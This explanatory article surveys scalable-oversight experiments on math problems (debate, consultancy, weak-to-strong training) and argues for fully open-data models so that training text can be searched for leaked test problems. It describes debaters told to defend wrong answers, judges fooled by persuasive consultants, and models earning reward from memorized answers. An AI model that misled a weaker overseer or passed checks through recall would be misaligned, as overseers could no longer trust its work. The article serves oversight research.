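# Using language models with fully open training data to rule out memorized math answers in oversight experiments

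## Oversight experiments on math problems, and what a fully open model is

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker overseer can correctly judge, or usefully train, a stronger AI model. Developers steer today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out that if a future assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, humans could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run.

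Researchers study that situation before it arises by building a small version of it. A stronger model, the subject of the experiment, stands in for the superhuman system. A weaker model stands in for the human as the overseer, though sometimes the overseer is a person.

### A weak judge and a word problem

Consider a school math problem: a bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many are left? The subject writes out a solution that ends in 24. The overseer reads the problem and the solution and marks the solution right or wrong. The experimenter then checks the overseer's mark against the answer key, which gives 24.

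Oversight experiments score the overseer, and an overseer that approves everything will score very well if the subject is nearly always right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a rule called OpenTrust, under which the judge always believes the subject. On a sample of grade-school problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% without any oversight.

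Experimenters therefore need wrong solutions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, produced them by having Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem. They ran the programs, kept one whose output matched the answer key and one whose output did not, and asked the overseer to pick between them. As a baseline, they also had the overseer pick without help. A stronger model's arguments are useful only if they make the overseer more accurate than this baseline.

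Math suits these experiments because answer keys are easy to get and hard to dispute, but it is a stand-in for tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research or summarizing very long documents. To mimic such tasks, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the key to measure results but keep it out of training, except in one comparison run, since a developer who had a key would simply train on it. Other checkable tasks can also serve as stand-ins. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles after finding that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or unreliably labeled.

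These experiments depend on the subject working the problem out. If the problem and its answer were in its training data, the subject may recall the answer instead. The experiment then measures how well the overseer handles a model that has already seen the answer, rather than one that reasons better than the overseer. The overseer may have seen the problem too, in which case it is stronger than the experimenter thinks.

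Most of the math comes from three places, all of them public:

- GSM8K (October 2021) holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems like the one about the rolls.
- MATH (March 2021) collects problems from high-school competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Researchers label the problems by year, so AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 became public early in those years.

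### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer, usually called the judge, picks between them. The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because the opponent can find the lie and show it to the judge. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates had three rounds of up to 150 words a turn, and the judge saw the debaters' arguments but not their private reasoning.

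The 2026 experiments, also at Google DeepMind, went further by training the subject on the judge's verdicts. One copy of the subject solves a problem and another criticizes the solution. The judge votes eight times, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If the solver gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The experimenter usually assigns the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues put it, a win for debate then shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half of the time.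 In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give on its own. Elasky and colleagues prefer this comparison because the consultant is not made to defend an answer it would reject.

The early results on math are modest. In the 2024 study, debate beat consultancy on every task, including GSM8K. But when the judge and debaters had the same information, as they do with a word problem, debate had little or no advantage over a weaker judge working alone. More worryingly, the judge in open consultancy found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a different score, which measures how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. On 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, consultancy scored worse than leaving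 the judge alone.

Weak-to-strong training drops the argument altogether and asks what a strong model learns from a poor teacher. Burns and colleagues set it up in three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct answers and test it. Its score is the weak performance.
2. The small model labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. A strong model, the student, trains on those labels, and its test score is the student performance.
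3. Another copy of the strong model trains on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A value of 1 means the student did as well with the weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and 0 means it did no better than its teacher. When a GPT-2-level model labeled examples for GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to rely on its own confident predictions.

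Comparing such figures across papers requires checking which accuracy each paper uses as the "weak" term. The debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues reports a gap recovered of roughly 45%. Peak accuracy was 74.7% for the subject trained through debate, 77.3% for the subject trained on the answer key, and 72.6% for a subject trained on the judge's verdicts with no critic. The 45% uses the 72.6% as the "weak" term. Burns and colleagues would instead use the judge's own accuracy on the problems, which was 66.7%, and this gives about 76% for the same run. Both figures are legitimate, but the first measures what the critic adds, while the second measures how far the subject got beyond its overseer.

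Burns and colleagues also point out a weakness in their design, which they call pretraining leakage. The pretraining data for their strong models included a lot of text by people who do these tasks well, so the ability may have been easier to bring out than it would be in a model that had gone beyond any human example. The extreme case is a test problem that appears in the training data with its answer.

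### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for a particular math problem. Models fall into three groups by how much their developers publish. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service, and neither its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) nor its training data are published. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 as examples in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 or Gemma 4. Researchers can retrain it or study its internal workings, but they can't read its training data. Liu and colleagues say this prevents, among other things, checks for contamination, which is the presence of test problems or their equivalents in the training data.

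A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code and usually its checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition with five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, recipes, and the values that guide the model's behavior. The training data matters most for an oversight experiment. Checkpoints are also useful because they let a researcher compare the model before and after it was trained on a given text.

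"Open data" can mean more than one thing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data mix, which is the text the model trained on, from the data pool, the larger collection from which the mix was drawn. Both are public. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the mix about 6 trillion, so a search of the pool can turn up a test problem that the model never saw. The mix may also repeat some documents, which affects how often the model saw a problem.

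### The stages of training

A search also has to cover the right training stages, because a modern model learns from several bodies of text in turn. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose, counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage, and acknowledges that developers divide and name the steps differently. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has a fairly typical sequence of stages.

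Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, code and scientific papers. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen math, code and question answering. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. In this stage, the model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practices on problems for a reward. For math problems, the reward depends on whether the model's answer is right.

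Midtraining is less than 2% of the size of pretraining here, but a search for memorized math answers needs to include it. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a small, fully open model from the chipmaker AMD whose first stage used about 4 trillion tokens of general text. For the second stage, they took problems from the training portion of GSM8K, had another model turn each into a short program, and changed the numbers to produce new problems with new answers. This is ordinary practice, and they did not use GSM8K's separate test problems. But the resulting 28.5 million tokens are closely modeled on a benchmark, and a search of the first stage alone would miss them. The post-training data also needs to be searched, since much of it consists of math problems with solutions.

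### The main fully open families

Pythia is the oldest family still in wide use. *Pythia* (2023) presents it as a suite for studying how models change with training and with size. The research group EleutherAI trained the models on the Pile, a collection of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. The group assembled the Pile in 2020 and described it in *The Pile* (2021). The models had no midtraining or post-training, so the Pile is all of their training data. GSM8K appeared after the Pile, so the benchmark as published cannot be in Pythia's training text. However, many of the competition problems in MATH had been online for years, so the Pile may include some of them.

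Ai2's OLMo line began in February 2024 with models trained on a corpus called Dolma. Ai2 followed with OLMo 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters (Ai2, 2024) and added a 32-billion-parameter version in March 2025 (Ai2, 2025). Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 and an improved version, 3.1, in December. Olmo 3 has a named, downloadable dataset for every training stage: Dolma 3 Mix for pretraining, Dolmino for midtraining, Longmino for long documents and Dolci for post-training.

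ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS developed Apertus. Xu and colleagues list all the datasets, with versions and licenses, and release the example answers and preference pairs from post-training. Version 1.5 continues from the version 1.0 models, so a search of the training data has to cover both versions. The training of version 1.0 suppressed word-for-word memorization, which should make the model less likely to reproduce a solution, though it could still have learned from the solution how to solve the problem.

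Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, a Stanford project, with Apertus and Olmo as releases that include data from every stage of development. They also class K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, as fully open but do not list it with these three, so a researcher should confirm what is available for its later stages before relying on a search.

The newest family is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30, 2026, with its training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation of models, and notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. The Olmicro models are base models, without post-training, so a researcher who wants an assistant or a reasoner has to add that stage and record what went into it.

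| Family | Released | Parameters | Pretraining text | Data from later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, 825 GiB | No later stages |
| OLMo 2 | 2024–2025 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7 and 13 billion models | Published |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens | Published for every stage |
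| Marin | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | Public web and code collections | Published |
| Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 | September 2025 and October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens for 1.0; 2 or 4 trillion more for 1.5 | Published for every stage of 1.5 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 billion | LLM360's TxT360 corpus | Confirm before use |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active per token | 7.1 trillion tokens | Data mixtures published for every stage |
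| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion tokens | Published for midtraining and long documents; no post-training |

None of these models is as capable as the best closed ones. Researchers planning oversight experiments have dealt with this in three ways, more in practice than by stating a position. Some study a fully open model, so that anyone can search its training text for the test problems. Others use frontier models and accept the uncertainty about their training data, reasoning that these are the systems overseers will have to deal with. A third group writes new problems that cannot have been in any model's training data, and can then test whichever model they like.

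## The case for models whose training data can be searched

The main argument for running oversight experiments on fully open models is that anyone with a model's full training text can check whether it contains a particular math problem, and anyone else can repeat the search. The developers of these models make this argument in general terms, without discussing oversight. Ettinger and colleagues want a release to make the "entire model flow" accessible, meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of data that went into the model. When they announced Olmo 3, they promised "full traceability back to training data". *Pythia* sets a more specific standard, that researchers should be able to link every checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then.

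If an experiment on Olmo 3 finds that a weak judge catches most of the wrong solutions in a debate, a skeptical reader may suspect that the debaters had memorized the problems. That reader can download the model's training data and search it for the problems. With a closed model, the reader has to infer from the model's behavior whether the problems were in the training data, or take the developer's word for it.

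The Pythia team listed Jurassic-1, a closed model, among those trained on the Pile, but had to establish this itself because the developers' paper discussed the Pile at length without saying they had used it. The team first got the model to reproduce training text through its public interface, then confirmed the finding with the developers in private.

Ettinger and colleagues have a similar worry about reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems for a reward. Most of the leading open research starts from models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. If that data included the test problems, a higher score after training may reflect recall. In their launch post, they say they are excited about this kind of research on Olmo 3 "precisely because everything is open", and cite two studies that raised suspicions that the Qwen models had been trained on problems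 from math benchmarks. The same objection applies to an oversight experiment that trains the subject on a judge's verdicts.

### Why a model's behavior is weak evidence

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's responses whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the text. A model should predict a text it trained on a little better than one it didn't. But models also predict formulaic text well, including school word problems, so a low loss on a problem is weak evidence that the model trained on it.

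Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, tested whether membership inference attacks can tell which texts Pythia models saw in training. They took a checkpoint from step 97,000 and sampled texts used before that step and texts used only afterwards. Because the training data had been shuffled, the two sets differed only in whether the model had seen them. They ran six published attacks on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a seen text above an unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than guessing. An earlier study, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), ran five attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using test data that included the Pile's math text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*,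 describes the earlier study's results as barely above chance.

The better results reported for membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a model was trained on a given text, often come from flawed tests. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the seen texts and articles from 2023 onwards as the unseen ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a simple classifier that used only the words in each article, not the model, picked out 94.7% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The problem also affects math. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an attack based on Pythia's loss scored 0.68 on the Pile's math text, barely above the 0.67 scored by a classifier without access to the model.

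Wang and colleagues cite recent work in which a stronger attack succeeded on pretraining data, but it was too expensive for them to try because it required pretraining many reference models for comparison.

Even a test with a good score would be hard to rely on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that convincing evidence needs a known false positive rate, which is how often the test flags text the model never saw. Measuring that rate would require a copy of the model trained without the text, and retraining a large model for this purpose is too expensive. They do accept some other kinds of proof, such as getting the model to reproduce the data, or planting marked text in advance and testing for it later. These methods can show that a model trained on a text, but an oversight researcher usually wants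 to show that a model did not train on a problem. A test that misses most of what a model has seen can't show this, because it will report almost any problem as unseen.

Completion tests have a similar problem. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that success doesn't prove the model was trained on the text. Its examples include a list of US presidents with their terms of office and a run of weekdays with their dates, which a model can continue from general knowledge or from the pattern. Failure is also weak evidence that the model never saw the problem. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test that gave a small OLMo 2 model the first 25 tokens of a training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. Many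 of the documents it could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate. A word problem that appeared once or twice in training could easily teach the model something even if the model can't complete it word for word.

Researchers with access to the weights can also look for contamination in a model's internal activations. Braun trained simple classifiers on Pythia's activations to separate suspect texts from comparable ones. The method found no contamination in any audit, even when other researchers had contaminated the checkpoints on purpose. For now, searching the training text is therefore the most direct way to check for contamination, and Braun notes that only this method identifies which documents leaked.

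### Searching for one GSM8K problem

One of GSM8K's test problems is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. The task is to find how much she makes a day, and the answer is $18. A researcher would search the training data for this problem as follows.

1. Normalize the text. Web pages often change the formatting of what they copy, so the search should ignore capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. A curly apostrophe in "Janet's" is enough to break a literal match.
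2. Cut the question into n-grams. It has 52 words, which gives 45 overlapping runs of eight words. The first is "janets ducks lay 16 eggs per day she", and the next starts one word later.
3. Look up every n-gram in the training text and count how many turn up in the same document. For Olmo 3's post-training data, Ettinger and colleagues counted a match when at least half of a test problem's 8-grams appeared in a training example. Here that would be 23 of the 45.
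4. Read the matching documents. One may be a copy of the whole benchmark with solutions, another a research paper that quotes the question as an example.
5. Search for the question and the answer separately, then together. A page with only the question may have taught the model the wording but not the solution. The bare answer, 18, is on countless pages, so the researcher should search for the worked solution, in which Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell.

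The threshold in step 3 allows for small edits. If a copy differs by one word in the middle of the question, eight of the 8-grams no longer match, but 37 still do. If all four numbers differ, only 19 match and the copy falls below the threshold, so a search can miss close variants of a problem.

Researchers can do much of this with infini-gram, a public search service. According to its *API Endpoint*, users can count how often a phrase occurs, find where it occurs and retrieve the surrounding text. They can also join two phrases with AND to find places where both occur within 100 tokens of each other by default, a limit they can raise to 1,000. This helps pair a question with its solution.

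A search can return zero matches even when the text is in the training data. The service matches a query only at token boundaries, and it searches the text as stored. Researchers can't normalize that text, so they should try several versions of a phrase. When one part of an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a random sample of them and may report zero for a pair that does occur. A search for Janet's ducks together with "18" would have this problem because "18" is so common.

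### How an index makes trillions of tokens searchable

Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long. The traditional shortcut is a table that counts every n-gram in the corpus, but these tables become enormous as the n-grams get longer. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. Five tokens are also too few to identify a math problem.

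They used a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Their toy example is the string "aabaca":

| Place in the list | Starting point | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix of the text, and alphabetical order puts the suffixes that start with that phrase next to each other. To count "a", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, here places 1 and 4, and gets four occurrences. The starting points of these suffixes show where the occurrences are in the text. The array stores only the starting points, since the program can read the suffixes from the text itself.

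Finding a phrase works like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program starts in the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. The engine splits large corpora into pieces of at most 500 billion tokens, and about 39 halvings narrow a list of that length to one entry. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase was.

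The index takes a lot of disk space. Each token needs two bytes for the text and five for its entry in the array. Building the index for the 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large machine. The public service covers the Pile's training text and all the training stages of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It doesn't list an index for Olmo 3, so a researcher who wants to search that model's data this way has to build one. At seven bytes per token, the pretraining mix alone would need about 42 terabytes.

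A newer engine uses a related structure, the FM-index, from which a program can also reconstruct the original text. Xu (2025) used it in *Infini-gram mini* to search large internet crawls and classed up to 74.2% of GSM8K as contaminated. We can't infer from this what any particular closed model was trained on, but a developer who used such a crawl without filtering it would probably have included much of the benchmark in the training data.

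### Tracing an answer back with OLMoTrace

The search for Janet's ducks starts from the test problem. Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool is built on infini-gram and covers pretraining, midtraining and post-training data.

The tool first finds the longest match starting at each position in the answer. It looks up all the text from that position to the end of the answer. The corpus rarely contains all of it, but the lookup still finds where it would appear in the alphabetical list. The entries on either side of that point are the closest matches, so comparing them with the answer shows how long the longest match is. Each piece of the index needs only one lookup per position, and the lookups can run in parallel.

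Most matches are short, common phrases, so the tool keeps only the matches that are long or contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how closely they fit the question and answer. The search and retrieval took about four and a half seconds per answer on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a 2024 AIME problem that involves choosing four numbers from ten. OLMoTrace found the calculation of the 210 possible choices, word for word, in the model's post-training data. This doesn't show that the problem itself was in the data, because the calculation is standard and many textbooks would write it the same way.

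In an oversight experiment, a trace like this could show whether a debater's argument repeats a published solution, even when a search for the question finds nothing. It can't show that the model took the argument from that solution, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of what the model wrote.

### How decon removes test problems

Developers also search training data to remove test problems before training. For Olmo 3's midtraining data, Ai2 wrote a program called decon, which indexes the benchmarks and then checks the training documents against that index. This makes sense when the list of test problems is fixed and the corpus is huge, because the benchmarks are small enough to keep in memory. A researcher who keeps looking up new problems is better off with an index of the corpus.

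The program works in stages:

1. It divides every benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read. It then records which items contain which n-grams.
2. It samples n-grams from each training document at a regular interval, the stride, without checking every position. Nearly all of them match nothing, so this saves a lot of time. A very common n-gram doesn't count as a hit by itself. The program moves forward one token at a time until it finds something more telling or the match ends.
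3. After a hit, it expands to the left and right, noting which benchmark items continue to match. An item drops out after 11 misses, so a few changed words don't end the comparison.
4. It scores how much of the item it found and removes the document if the score passes a threshold.

Rare n-grams count for more in the score:

overlap = total weight of the item's n-grams found in the document / total weight of all the item's n-grams

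An n-gram about Janet's ducks would weigh more than one from "how much does she make", which appears in many word problems. For an item with a question and an answer, the question normally contributes 75% of the score and the answer 25%. A document that matches 90% of the question by weight and all of the answer would score 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.925. The program also looks for the answer near the question, since a matching number elsewhere in a long document is weak evidence that the document contains the item. It lowers the scores of short texts, except for perfect matches, because a short overlap can easily be a coincidence.

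These rules came partly from mistakes. The first version failed to remove SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a data preparation error. It also mishandled DROP, whose items pair a long passage with a short question. The passage often comes from a public source, so finding it in the training data doesn't show that the question is there. Ai2 changed the program to score questions, answers and passages separately. The question counts most toward the score, and the answer and passage provide supporting evidence when the question is short or has been edited. For multiple-choice items, the program now compares the full text of the answers, since the letters A to D match almost anything. Ettinger and colleagues set the threshold after reading many matches and released settings that reproduce both the early and final versions.

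The program found that some existing collections Ai2 had planned to use contained complete test or validation sets, with benchmark questions pasted into templates. It also found that all of GSM8K had leaked into the midtraining data. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely on the developer to find and report the contamination.

This doesn't establish that Olmo 3 is clean, though. Ai2 ran decon on the midtraining and long-document data but not on the roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, because of evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The Pythia team, however, found that a text's place in the training order made no difference to whether the model memorized it. Given that disagreement, leaving pretraining text out of a search seems unwise.

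### What publication dates can settle

A search is sometimes unnecessary because the training data is older than the test problems. Pythia was trained only on the Pile, which predates GSM8K's newly written problems, so it can't have been trained on them. The Pythia models came out in 2023, but their training data was already fixed. The Pile may still contain older problems that can be solved the same way, though, and the argument no longer holds if a researcher fine-tunes Pythia on newer data without checking that data.

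The argument depends on when each problem first appeared, so it fails for MATH, which is also newer than the Pile but collects older contest problems.

Date cutoffs are harder to use with newer models. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes web pages that Ai2 collected between September 2024 and June 2025, and AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 were both public by the end of that period. Yet the model card for Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* gives December 2023 as the date cutoff, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the model can't have seen either contest. Ettinger and colleagues describe both contests as decontaminated, so the problems may well be absent, but that would be due to filtering rather than the cutoff date. Researchers can catch such mismatches because the training data is published.

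### What a known training order adds

A model may not have trained on a math problem that appears in its corpus. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, which left out roughly a tenth of the corpus. The Pythia team published a script that reproduces the training data batch by batch, in the original order, so a researcher can check whether a model trained on a matching document and, if so, at which step.

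The team also saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If a contest problem appeared in the training data at step 60,400, a researcher can give it to the checkpoints from steps 60,000 and 61,000 and compare the results. Other text in those 1,000 steps will also have changed the model, so a fair comparison needs similar problems that did not appear in them. Some Pythia models made about one and a half passes over a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, so the researcher may also have to check for a second exposure.

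Pythia models of all sizes were trained on the data in the same order. If a weak-to-strong experiment used a small Pythia model as the overseer and a large one from the same version of the suite as the subject, any leaked problem would have appeared at the same step in both models' training. The larger model may still have memorized more of it, but the experimenter would know that both models had been trained on it.

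Researchers can even rerun part of the training with different text. The Pythia team did this to study gender bias, repeating the last 7% and the last 21% of training after changing most pronouns to feminine ones. Researchers could remove a set of math problems in the same way and compare the retrained model with the original. Pythia is too weak at math to be the subject of many oversight experiments, but Wang and colleagues note that the training order is also available for OLMo.

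### The math problems of Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Of the models in the Olmo release, Olmo 3 RL-Zero is the closest to a ready-made test bed for such experiments. Ai2 trained the base model directly with reinforcement learning, without first training it on example answers or preferences. The model card describes the resulting models as experimental and intended for studying this kind of training. The reward in math depends on the final answer, so researchers need problems whose answers the model hasn't memorized.

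Ai2 started from four existing collections: DAPO Math, Klear-Reasoner Math, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Omega. The team removed duplicates and non-English problems from DAPO. The other three were much larger, so the team grouped their problems by meaning and kept one from each group. This reduces the number of reworded duplicates, which n-gram matching would miss.

The team then filtered the problems against the pretraining data, to keep the model from earning its reward from memory, and against the evaluation data, to keep it from being tested on problems it had practiced. Finally, the team removed every problem that the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left about 13,300 problems.

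For the filtering, Ettinger and colleagues refer to the rule they used on other post-training data, which uses 8-grams and a threshold of one half. To avoid false alarms, they had adjusted the rule to ignore stock phrases. It also ignores n-grams made up mostly of single characters, because unrelated solutions share many strings of math symbols. But they describe the rule only for comparing training examples with evaluation sets, and don't explain how they applied it to trillions of tokens of pretraining text. In their overview, they write that they also filtered against midtraining data, but they omit this from the detailed account. As a further check, they trained the model with random rewards and saw no improvement on the benchmarks.

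An oversight researcher who wants to use these problems should repeat the search, which the published data allows. It is also worth checking which dataset a given model used, because the card for the 3.1 math model lists the math problems in one place and a set of coding problems in another, apparently by mistake.

The final filter kept only problems that the base model failed at least once in eight attempts. This happens to suit oversight work, which needs wrong solutions.

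## The case for testing oversight on frontier models

Oversight matters most for models that are more capable than whoever is checking them, and the strongest models are closed. A researcher who runs a debate with Olmo 3 can find out whether the debaters saw the problems in training. But if the judge catches most of their mistakes, the mistakes may have been easy to catch. A stronger model would make fewer and subtler mistakes, and the researcher still wouldn't know whether the judge could catch those.

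Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that researchers want scalable oversight, or methods of supervising a stronger model, for settings with "a significant capabilities asymmetry" between the model and its judge. They also call it a fundamental limitation that "we can only experiment with currently-existing models", which means that any conclusion about superhuman systems is an extrapolation. They don't tell researchers to pick the strongest models available, but frontier models require less extrapolation because they are closer to superhuman systems than models that are a year or more behind.

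Their own experiment includes a simple extrapolation. They measured how persuasive the judge found each subject, then checked whether the advantage of arguing for the truth grew or shrank as subjects became more persuasive. It grew in debate but showed no significant trend in consultancy. With only five subjects and easy problems, the experiment only demonstrates the method. Extending the trend upward requires stronger subjects.

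Weak models are also a problem because experimenters often instruct the model being tested to defend a wrong answer, and a weak one may do so unconvincingly. A judge that rejects the answer will then look more capable than it is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such results assume current models can simulate misaligned behavior "reasonably well".

The tasks also have to be difficult for the judge. Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks "hard enough that weak judges often fail". But the subject has to solve a good share of them, or the judge has no stronger model to oversee.

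### How far fully open models trail the frontier

How much ability a researcher gives up depends on which fully open model they choose. Pythia is barely usable as a subject. It has poor general knowledge and, as Ai2 points out, can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. The 2024 debates by Kenton and colleagues could run to 900 words, and a debate that long would leave Pythia little room for a long solution. The new Olmicro models can handle 64,000 tokens, and Ai2 reports that post-training substantially improves even the smallest ones' math, but all of them are very small.

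Olmo 3.1 is a much better candidate. Ettinger and colleagues report these percentage scores for models with public training data and for two open-weight models of similar size. GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Training data | MATH | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B Instruct | Public | 36.2 | 0.1 | 27.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Public | 49.2 | 0.9 | 36.4 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | Public | 94.5 | 70.3 | 64.0 |
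| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Public | 96.2 | 78.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Not public | 95.4 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | Not public | 96.7 | 78.8 | 67.4 |

OLMo 2 32B solved almost none of the problems on AIME 2025, but Olmo 3.1, released nine months later, solved more than three quarters of them. It scored higher than Qwen 3 32B and close to the newer Qwen 3 VL, so publishing the training data doesn't seem to have made it worse at contest math, at least compared with models of its own size. On graduate-level science, it scored about ten points below both Qwen models.

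Contest math no longer separates good models from the best ones, though. A judge that approved every answer Olmo 3.1 gave on MATH would be right 96.2% of the time. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that frontier models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, by September 2026. They have also begun to solve open problems. A LessWrong post by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Olmo 3.1's lowest math score in the table by Ettinger and colleagues was 53.4%, on the Omega benchmark.

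### A stronger fully open model

K2-Horizon has replaced Olmo 3.1 as the strongest candidate. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released it in September 2026 as the successor to K2-V2. It comes in six sizes, and the largest has 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares this largest model with four open-weight models released around the same time, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. It came first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, on one test of tool use. Its developers name expert-level scientific reasoning as its main gap, which is a drawback for oversight experiments because human overseers are most likely to need help with expert work.

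The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free*, quotes early September results from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. K2-Horizon, the best fully open model, scored 47. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and ranked third, behind two Claude models, so K2-Horizon trailed the leader by at least 15 points. Closed developers have released stronger models since.

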